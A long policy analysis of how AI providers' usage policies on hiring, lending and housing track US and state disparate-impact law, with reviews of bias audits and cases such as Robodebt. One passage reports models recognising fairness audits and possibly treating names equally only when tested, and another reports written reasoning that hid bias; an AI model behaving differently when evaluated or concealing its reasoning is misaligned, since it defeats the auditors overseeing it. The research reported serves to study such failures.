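Regulation B had recognized disparate impact claims since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule ending this recognition, and the rule took effect on July 21. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it essentially unchanged.

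The dispute is mainly about the wording of the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws whose text refers to the effects of an action, whereas the Act only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The bureau also worries that lenders afraid of liability may consider race when they design their policies, which the Act is supposed to prevent.

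Opponents reply that Congress expected these claims. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Title VII also uses language like "on the basis of" and that regulators of both parties had accepted the claims for fifty years. The legislative history strongly favors the opponents, but the current Supreme Court usually gives more weight to a statute's text, and Title VII has a separate clause about practices that "adversely affect" people.

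The new rule still forbids a lender from using a neutral factor as a proxy for race if the lender intends to discriminate. The intent requirement may matter a lot for AI, because a model can find such a proxy without anyone intending it. Suppose a lender trains a model on repayment records, and the model learns to give lower scores to customers of certain shops, most of whom are Black. The lender would have needed a good business reason to use this signal under the old rule, but now a borrower would have to prove an intent to discriminate that the lender may never have had.

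Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026, but did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that briefing runs until January 12, 2027, and predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed on October 29.

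Two of the plaintiffs in the first case, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis to lenders, so they have a financial interest in the old rule. But less legal exposure could also lead to more harm, because lenders buy this testing partly out of fear of disparate impact claims. If they stop buying it, they may not notice that a model is unfairly rejecting people.

### What survived

The statutes are unchanged. *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025), a note on the EEOC memo by the law firm Venable, points out that private plaintiffs can still bring employment claims for disparate impact under Title VII.

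In lending, federal liability for disparate impact now depends on the type of loan. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim over a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act. For a car loan or a credit card, she would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or rely on state law. The Act also protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So a car lender that relies on the new rule in 2026 probably won't owe federal damages for doing so, regardless of how the lawsuits over the rule end.

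The rule also left in place Regulation B's requirement that lenders explain a denial. Lenders that use complex models must still give specific and accurate reasons, as they had to before the CFPB issued its circulars.

Lawyers have mostly advised caution. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* tells lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

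### New rules in the states and Europe

State enforcement continued while federal agencies pulled back. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that the company had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The federal government had recently been warning lenders about both practices.

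Other states wrote new rules:

- **California** extended its employment discrimination rules to automated systems in October 2025. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027.
- **New Jersey** issued disparate impact rules on December 15, 2025. They cover employment and housing and will also affect lenders' use of AI, according to FairPlay AI, which sells fairness testing.
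- **Illinois** has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect since January 1, 2026, the start date that AI Law Tracker lists. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use it.
- **Texas** chose a narrower approach. Its AI law, which also started in January 2026, bans systems that someone develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact isn't enough to prove intent.

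The National Consumer Law Center found that every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, but that not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group, notes that Illinois and New Jersey preserved or strengthened disparate impact in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

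Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. xAI sued to stop it in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower but still significant. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), describes the new law's main requirements. A deployer must tell people before it uses an automated system for an important decision. If the result goes against them, the deployer must explain the decision within 30 days and let them correct mistakes in their data or ask for "meaningful human review".

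The new Colorado law's immediate effect on legal exposure is probably modest. Individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most violators get 60 days to fix a problem first. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce complains that this promise isn't binding and wants at least a year's delay (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

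The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and as of late November 2026 the Colorado and California rules were still due to start on January 1, 2027.

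Providers with European customers also had to consider the AI Act. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began that August. The duties for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, were originally set to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, which would postpone this exposure but not remove it.

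### The policies on the same timeline

The table puts the main legal changes next to changes in the usage policies.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The EEOC removes its guidance on hiring algorithms | Less federal exposure |
| April–May 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14281, and the CFPB withdraws its circulars | Less federal exposure |
| September 15, 2025 | The EEOC tells staff to close disparate impact complaints | Less federal exposure |
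| September 15, 2025 | Anthropic limits its extra requirements to consumer-facing outputs | Looser restriction |
| October 2025 | California's employment rules take effect | More state exposure |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's new policy prohibits unreviewed high-stakes decisions, including in jobs, credit and housing | No sign of loosening |
| December 2025–January 2026 | New Jersey issues its rules, and the Illinois and Texas laws start | More state exposure |
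| July 21, 2026 | The CFPB's lending rule takes effect | Less federal exposure |
| By August 2026 | SpaceXSI has prohibited high-stakes automated decisions | Tighter restriction |
| November 12, 2026 | Anthropic drops the consumer-facing limit | Tighter restriction |
| November 20, 2026 | OpenAI extends its rule from decisions to other actions | Tighter restriction |
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado's law and California's privacy rules start | More state exposure |

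Google and AWS have not revised their policies since January 2025, so their restrictions stayed in place. That is weak evidence, because a company may leave a policy unchanged for years without deciding to keep everything in it.

The EEOC memo can't have caused Anthropic's 2025 change, because Anthropic had announced the change a month earlier. The change only looks like support for the exposure view because it took effect on the day of the memo. It could have been a response to the executive order in April, but it also covered legal advice, which has little to do with disparate impact. Anthropic said it made the change because more businesses were using Claude.

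The reversal is harder to explain by legal exposure. By November 2026 the CFPB had ended disparate impact claims under Regulation B, and the Justice Department had declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. Federal liability gave providers even less reason to restrict AI use in hiring and lending than in 2025, but Anthropic extended its rules to employers' software again.

Lending is the clearest case of restrictions staying in place after federal liability shrank. Anthropic revised its policy in November 2026, four months after the federal rule on lending weakened, but did not add loan approvals to its exemption for favorable decisions. OpenAI also kept credit on its list of restricted uses.

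SpaceXSI's behavior is also hard to explain by legal exposure alone. When it was called xAI, the company challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but by August its policy banned automated decisions in most of the areas that law had covered. The company may have objected to the state's other requirements, or to regulation in general, while being willing to impose similar duties on its customers.

### Why legal exposure could still explain the result

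The federal retreat mostly helped deployers, since providers like Anthropic had little federal exposure to begin with. Workday, meanwhile, kept losing important rulings, which made vendors' exposure look worse. A provider worried mainly about a similar lawsuit would have had no reason to loosen its restrictions.

A provider also writes one policy for the whole country. Suppose a claim over a car lender's model costs the lender $3 million on average, including the cases it wins. These invented numbers show the yearly chance of a claim before and after the federal retreat:

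| Source of the claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | 2% | 0% |
| Private suit under federal law | 3% | 1% |
| State enforcement | 1% | 3% |
| Total | 6% | 4% |
| Lender's yearly exposure | $180,000 | $120,000 |

In a state with no enforcement of its own, the lender's exposure would drop from $150,000 to $30,000. But a national provider can't easily relax its rule only for customers in such states. If it cares about its customers' exposure, it will probably write its policy with states like New Jersey and California in mind.

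The state rules may explain why Anthropic tightened its policy when it did. Its new version took effect seven weeks before the California and Colorado rules. California's privacy rules apply when a business uses technology to make an important decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Anthropic's policy has almost the same requirements. It replaced the 2024 version's "qualified professional" with someone who has relevant training or experience and the power to change the recommendation. A customer that follows Anthropic's policy may therefore avoid much of California's rule.

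Colorado gives providers a different reason to be specific about prohibited uses. In discrimination suits under state law, a developer and a deployer will share liability according to their fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A provider that prohibits rejecting applicants without human review can argue that an employer who did so wasn't using the model as intended. It isn't clear how often this argument will help, since Colorado excludes some general-purpose language tools from the law.

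These matches also fit the view that providers borrow from legislators. A policy team that wanted a good definition of human review could have taken California's even if it wasn't worried about lawsuits. Borrowing also explains why credit stayed on the lists after the federal rule weakened. The harm view explains that equally well, because a change in the CFPB's rule doesn't reduce the harm to a wrongly refused borrower. But the harm view doesn't explain the timing of the 2026 changes, which Anthropic presented as clarifications and not as a response to new evidence about hiring or lending.

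The exposure view is harder to defend in criminal justice. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate impact rules, which had covered police departments that receive its funding, and California's new privacy rules don't apply to the police. Yet Anthropic kept its ban, and the 2026 version names more kinds of decisions than the 2024 version. Anthropic may have added them before the repeal, and police departments still face many constitutional claims, but fear of disparate impact suits seems unlikely to have kept the ban in place.

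## Measured harm in hiring, credit and housing

US discrimination law is strongest in hiring, credit and housing, so a provider that based its restrictions on legal exposure would restrict AI use in all three. A provider that based them on harm would do so only where automated decisions leave people worse off than human decisions do. In hiring, studies that compare the two directly mostly suggest that automated decisions leave people better off. In credit, the answer depends on the type of software. In housing, the best-known evidence comes from lawsuits, which provide very little measurement of harm.

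### Three kinds of evidence

Bias is easiest to find in a test. Researchers give a model two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the answers differ. This isolates the effect of that detail, but nobody gets or loses a job, and the test may be very different from the product an employer uses.

Records from a system in use can show a disparity in deployment, such as a hiring tool passing 50% of men and 40% of women. The applicants are real, but the gap could come from their qualifications or from filters that a recruiter chose. The gap also doesn't show whether recruiters would have done better without the tool.

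To measure harm directly, researchers have to show what happened to affected people because of the system. The best way is to randomly assign some applicants to the system and others to human decision-makers, then compare the results.

| Domain | Bias in tests | Disparities in deployment | Losses traced to people | Software compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Many audits, with conflicting results | Large studies of real applicants | Field experiments, mostly on AI interviews | Often as good or better |
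| Credit | Several audits of language models | Good mortgage data, but on older software | Very little | Older software probably better on access; some language models worse |
| Housing | Unclear for tenant screening | Studies of housing aid and home valuation | Individual court cases | Unclear |

### How employers treat identical applicants

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job got four pairs of applications, and one applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, so a Black applicant would have to send roughly 43 applications to hear from ten employers, compared with about 40 for a similar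 white applicant.

A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favored men and others favored women, and these preferences offset each other. A graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered an applicant's contact rate by 0.6 percentage points.

Some of these employers may have used screening software. But the gaps were similar whichever outside company ran an employer's application website, so Kline and colleagues think software is unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

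### Audits of language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job postings and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443:

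*(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points*

This matches the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. (Gao and colleagues give the human gap as 1.6 points, but 2.1 is the original study's own headline figure.)

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favored women. OpenAI's models went from favoring white names to slightly favoring Black names, and then to no clear gap in GPT-5.4-mini. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers changed how they train models to behave, though the study can't confirm this.

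A bias toward Black names still harms the white applicants who lose interviews because of it. But recent models typically favor Black names by less than employers favor white names.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the acceptance rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

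Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect in the study. An employer can fix this by shuffling the list, but only if it knows about the problem.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognize this sort of test. When they asked models what a set of identical applications was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The models had ranked every such set as a tie. A model might therefore treat names equally in an audit but not in actual use. The researchers made the test less obvious by mixing applications of different quality, and they still found no clear racial gap in hiring rankings. However, they used only 12 basic profiles in each domain, and names were the only sign of race or gender.

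The result can also reverse when a model does something other than accept or reject people. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions, and asked for salary estimates. The estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference was $899 in the main test.

The versions differed in more than names, though. For example, a male version might describe a professional as "technical" where the female version used "understanding". Where Keita and colleagues detected a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Still, it seems a model could get more women interviewed and then suggest paying them less.

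### Why the audits disagree

Simple anti-bias instructions often remove bias in simple tests, as Tamkin and colleagues found with Claude 2.0. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested such instructions in more realistic conditions by adding the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the anti-bias instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favor of Black and female candidates.

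The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. A recruiter who read it would have seen a neutral-sounding explanation for each decision.

Removing names from résumés helps reduce bias, but it may not be enough. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favored women on Japanese résumés, and the gap nearly disappeared without the names. But Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to an affiliation with Morehouse or Howard, two historically Black colleges. An employer can't remove every such detail without removing qualifications too.

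Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the models. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and neutralized them while the model ran, which brought every gap below 2.5 points. Employers that use Claude or GPT can't do this because they have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic and OpenAI do have access, but their usage policies rely on customers to catch the bias through human review.

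The wording of a job posting can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive language in a posting lowered women's scores, while more cooperative language partly reversed the effect. A model might therefore treat women fairly for a nursing job and badly for a sales job because employers advertise them differently, so auditing the model alone can't show that every hiring tool built on it is fair.

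These results are mild evidence against the harm explanation. GPT-3.5 was still in use when Anthropic first restricted hiring decisions in 2023, and it had roughly the same racial bias as large employers. Newer models do better on this measure, yet Anthropic's 2026 policy is stricter than its 2025 policy. A provider that based its rules on harm might have relaxed them instead. The evidence is only mild because equal treatment of names doesn't show that a model chooses the right people.

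### Hiring tools in use

Evidence from deployed tools is less reassuring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that software from the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and the software scores them using a model (not a language model) that pymetrics trained partly on how the employer's current staff played.

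The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. But those figures combine 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.62% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

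Adverse impact on Black applicants varied widely by type of job. It occurred in 16.7% of positions in computing and mathematics and 3.1% of those in sales.

At the positions with adverse impact, the software would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants if it had passed them at the same rate as the most favored group. This is the closest the study comes to counting losses, but employers would have hired only some of those people, and the data don't show who was qualified or whom recruiters would have chosen without the software. Nearly 60% of applicants gave no race, so Bommasani and colleagues probably undercounted the positions with adverse impact.

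Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. This figure looks similar to the one for pymetrics, but it is only a rough human comparison because the experiment compared identical applicants, while pymetrics screened people who may have differed in relevant ways.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency. Agency staff choose search terms, a commercial platform returns matching candidates, and staff pick a shortlist from them, so the study could not separate the software's effect from that of the staff. Men and women had almost equal chances overall, but for mid-salary jobs women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records.

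The agency kept no record of how staff chose search terms, and the vendor did not reveal how its matching worked. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, and nobody can be sure whether the platform or the staff improved.

### Experiments with real applicants

The strongest evidence on losses comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a study conducted with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly gave applicants an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications. Recruiters reviewed all the interviews and made every hiring decision.

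The recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and keep it for at least a month. The AI interviews covered more topics and drew out more information that recruiters found useful.

The extra offers do not seem to have been mistakes. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no fall in the productivity of the workers hired. The firm offered a job to anyone it considered good enough, so hiring one applicant didn't necessarily mean rejecting another. By the formula used earlier, the harm from these AI interviews was probably negative on average.

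In a survey, 3.30% of respondents in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. But about 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at the firm after the study.

Other kinds of automated interview deter many more people. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned about 3,300 US applicants for technology jobs to different interview formats. About 85% continued when they didn't have to do an interview, but only about 40% did when they had to record answers with no interviewer present, and women were less likely than men to finish. People would have assessed some of the recordings, so the format may have deterred applicants more than the AI did.

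Recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored interviews with the same 1,019 applicants, and the AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting who would have a successful career a year later. The share of women on its shortlists would have been over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of people from underrepresented racial groups over 7 points higher. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on an applicant's first answer.

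Part of the AI's advantage could be circular. Most Fortune 100 companies used the same assessment tool, so an applicant who scored well in the experiment might also have scored well with other employers and got a job that way. Avery and colleagues still provide fairly good evidence that human assessment is easy to improve on.

In another experiment, an AI interviewed software and data specialists and gave recruiters a report on each one. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of the candidates recruiters shortlisted with these reports passed the final interview, compared with 29% when recruiters had only résumés and an automated résumé score. The manager conducting the final interview didn't know which group a candidate came from. The difference is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.5 points. Two of the four researchers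 work at the company that makes the AI interviewer.

Better selection clearly benefits the employer. It can also reduce the number of mistaken rejections, though not the total number of rejections when the number of jobs is fixed. About 75% of the people invited never completed the AI interview, and Aka and colleagues couldn't tell how many of them would have been good at the job.

People kept control of the decisions in both this experiment and Jabarian and Henkel's. Most usage policies already allow AI to assist in this way, so the results provide little evidence about the unreviewed rejections that the policies restrict.

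### Credit

In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites these federal figures as background to its own tests.

Most of the gap disappears among applicants with similar finances. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data on 2018 and 2019 mortgage applications. They accounted for credit scores, debts, incomes and the recommendations of automated underwriting software, which assesses whether a loan meets the standards of government-backed mortgage programs. The remaining gap in denials was about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

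The remaining gap may not all be due to discrimination. It was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at stricter ones. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than their recorded risks would predict. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that lenders were probably responding partly to risks missing from the data, such as low savings.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller racial gaps in who gets a loan and slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay. The software cannot use race or neighborhood, but lenders can depart from its recommendations. This older form of automation has probably made access to mortgages more equal, though lenders that use it may differ from others in ways that also affect who gets a loan.

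Bhutta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement since the 1990s to better compliance with fair lending law, and warn that discrimination could become more common if enforcement weakened. If lenders discriminate less because they might be sued, low measured harm in mortgages could be a result of high legal exposure. A provider that dropped its restriction because measured harm was low might then cause the harm to return.

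Their result also covers only differences in treatment between people with the same financial risk. A lender can still deny a mortgage to a family whose credit score is low because of past discrimination, and the study counts that denial as a legitimate response to risk.

General-purpose language models look worse than this older software in some tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave real mortgage applications to models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. In their main results, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant for the same chance of approval.

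GPT-4 Turbo's racial approval gap was 8.5 percentage points among applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points among those with low scores. Both are several times the unexplained gap that Bhutta and colleagues found among real lenders. However, the prompts in this test stated the applicant's race, which lenders are not allowed to consider. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when only names or cities suggested race.

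Greater risk does not seem to justify these results. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. When the researchers disclosed race, the models still recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same measured credit risk.

An instruction to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the average gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Later research casts doubt on how widely that solution works. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from minority neighborhoods. For each one, they created a second version with the same applicant finances but a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. They submitted both versions to four small open-weight models.

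Three of the models denied the minority-neighborhood version of an application significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Anti-bias instructions did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

Mistral's model had almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the one with the minority neighborhood. Across the models, anti-bias instructions also increased the disparity in how often they gave the vague reason "Other". A borrower can't do much about a reason like that, and Regulation B requires lenders to give specific ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the explanations as well as the approval rates.

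This study supports the finding that language models can treat mortgage applicants unequally, but it doesn't directly replicate the earlier study. It used different models and, instead of the applicant's race, stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighborhood, which a sensible lender would leave out. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, using names as the only signal, and found no significant gap in lending. Either newer models are fairer or names affect them less than neighborhood statistics do, but the studies differ too much to tell which.

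Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models to underwrite mortgages. None of these tests involved borrowers who lost loans, and such losses are hard to trace. A lender can see whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have, so its records can't show which denials were wrong.

The evidence on credit still supports the harm explanation more than the evidence on hiring does. In at least some tests, language models increased racial gaps that existing lenders and software had kept fairly small. This is a good reason to keep restricting general-purpose models, even if other kinds of automation have helped.

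### Housing

The lawsuits against SafeRent and CoreLogic don't show how often tenant screening goes wrong. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) also lists a 2024 complaint against Tenant Turner, which allegedly kept people with housing vouchers from booking viewings. A complaint like this identifies a possible problem, but it doesn't show how many people were affected or what landlords would have done without the software.

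We can trace Mikhail Arroyo's fourteen-month wait for an apartment to a particular decision. His case also shows why an error rate would be hard to define. The charge in his report was real, so a study that counted only false records would miss the harm, which came from treating the charge as a reason to refuse him a home.

Screening can also mistakenly attach another person's eviction or conviction to an applicant. To measure the total harm, researchers would have to count false records and bad judgments, then compare them with the decisions of landlords who had no screening report. The lawsuits don't provide data on either.

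In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied a tool that helps decide who gets housing assistance in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It replaced a questionnaire that researchers had criticized as racially biased. The new tool gave similar scores to different racial groups, and staff followed its scores more closely than they had followed the questionnaire's. But Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps in who received help had shrunk. Because they compared two tools, their results don't show whether staff would have done better without either.

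*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes research by the Urban Institute, a think tank, that reportedly found automated valuations were too low for homes in Black-majority neighborhoods compared with similar homes in white-majority ones. Owners of undervalued homes could lose money on a sale or be able to borrow less against the house. Human appraisers may make the same mistake, so it isn't clear how much of the loss is due to automation.

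A provider probably could not have ranked housing above other domains using evidence like this. A cautious provider might restrict AI use in housing anyway, because losing a home is so serious that waiting for better data would be reckless.

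## Harm and remedies in public benefits and criminal justice

Harm from automated decisions is easier to count in public benefits than in housing, because agencies record what they pay and reclaim, and lawsuits and inquiries have made some of those records public. In the largest cases, these decisions hurt tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Many waited years for compensation, and some got none. In criminal justice, fewer cases are known, but the harm is often more severe.

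### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's income totals covered the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported (Whiteford, 2021, *Debt by design*). If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

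*Is Robodebt targeting pensioners now*, by the Australian pensioners' group CPSA, gives a simplified example. Someone is unemployed all year except for four weeks of full-time work, which pay A$4,000. The benefit is A$750 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights with earnings | 2 | 26 |
| Earnings in each | A$2,000 | A$154 |
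| Benefit lost in each | A$750 | A$77 |
| Benefit lost over the year | A$1,500 | A$2,000 |

Averaging creates a debt of A$500 for someone who reported everything correctly. The error arises because a benefit can't fall below zero. In the two weeks when this person earned A$2,000, they lost their whole A$750 benefit and could lose no more, but when the same earnings are spread over the year, every dollar reduces their benefit.

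The error could be much larger for people who claimed benefits for only part of the year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then stops work and claims benefits until June. At the same rates, averaging counts A$1,000 she did not earn in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. She would seem to owe A$6,500 when she owes nothing.

According to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented Deanna Amato, the government claimed she owed A$2,754 and took her tax refund of over A$1,700 before she had spoken to anyone about the debt. After she sued, officials recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

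Irregular earnings were normal among the people Robodebt targeted. Whiteford later analyzed government data for a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry. He reports in Austaxpolicy that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Averaging therefore gave a bad estimate for almost everyone with earnings.

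Before Robodebt, officials checked each mismatch and obtained records from employers. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Whiteford found that the number of cases rose from about 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the next year.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Some of the 433,000 did owe money when officials recalculated their debts properly. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

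The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was unlawful, and it agreed the next year to refund what it had collected. It also paid A$112 million in a class action settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the settlement wrote that there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was illegal.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of internal documents, which let the victims allege that officials had known or hadn't cared. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The harm hadn't changed since 2021, but the new evidence made it far more expensive for the government. In March 2026, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission had engaged in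 serious corrupt conduct.

About 125,000 people have registered for the new robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says these payments should arrive by March 2027, while people who want their losses assessed individually will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

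### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Staff received no explanation of why the model had flagged someone, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

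Most of the financial damage came from what the authority did after a check. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority often treated them as entitled to nothing. Suppose a family's childcare cost €20,000, of which the benefit covered €18,000. If the parents had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the authority could demand the whole €18,000 back because of a €500 shortfall. It also refused many families a manageable repayment plan.

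This rule was the authority's reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A more accurate risk model wouldn't have helped much, because it would have found more parents with small errors and exposed them to the same demand. Some of the worst cases didn't depend on the model, because investigators had targeted every family that used a particular childcare agency.

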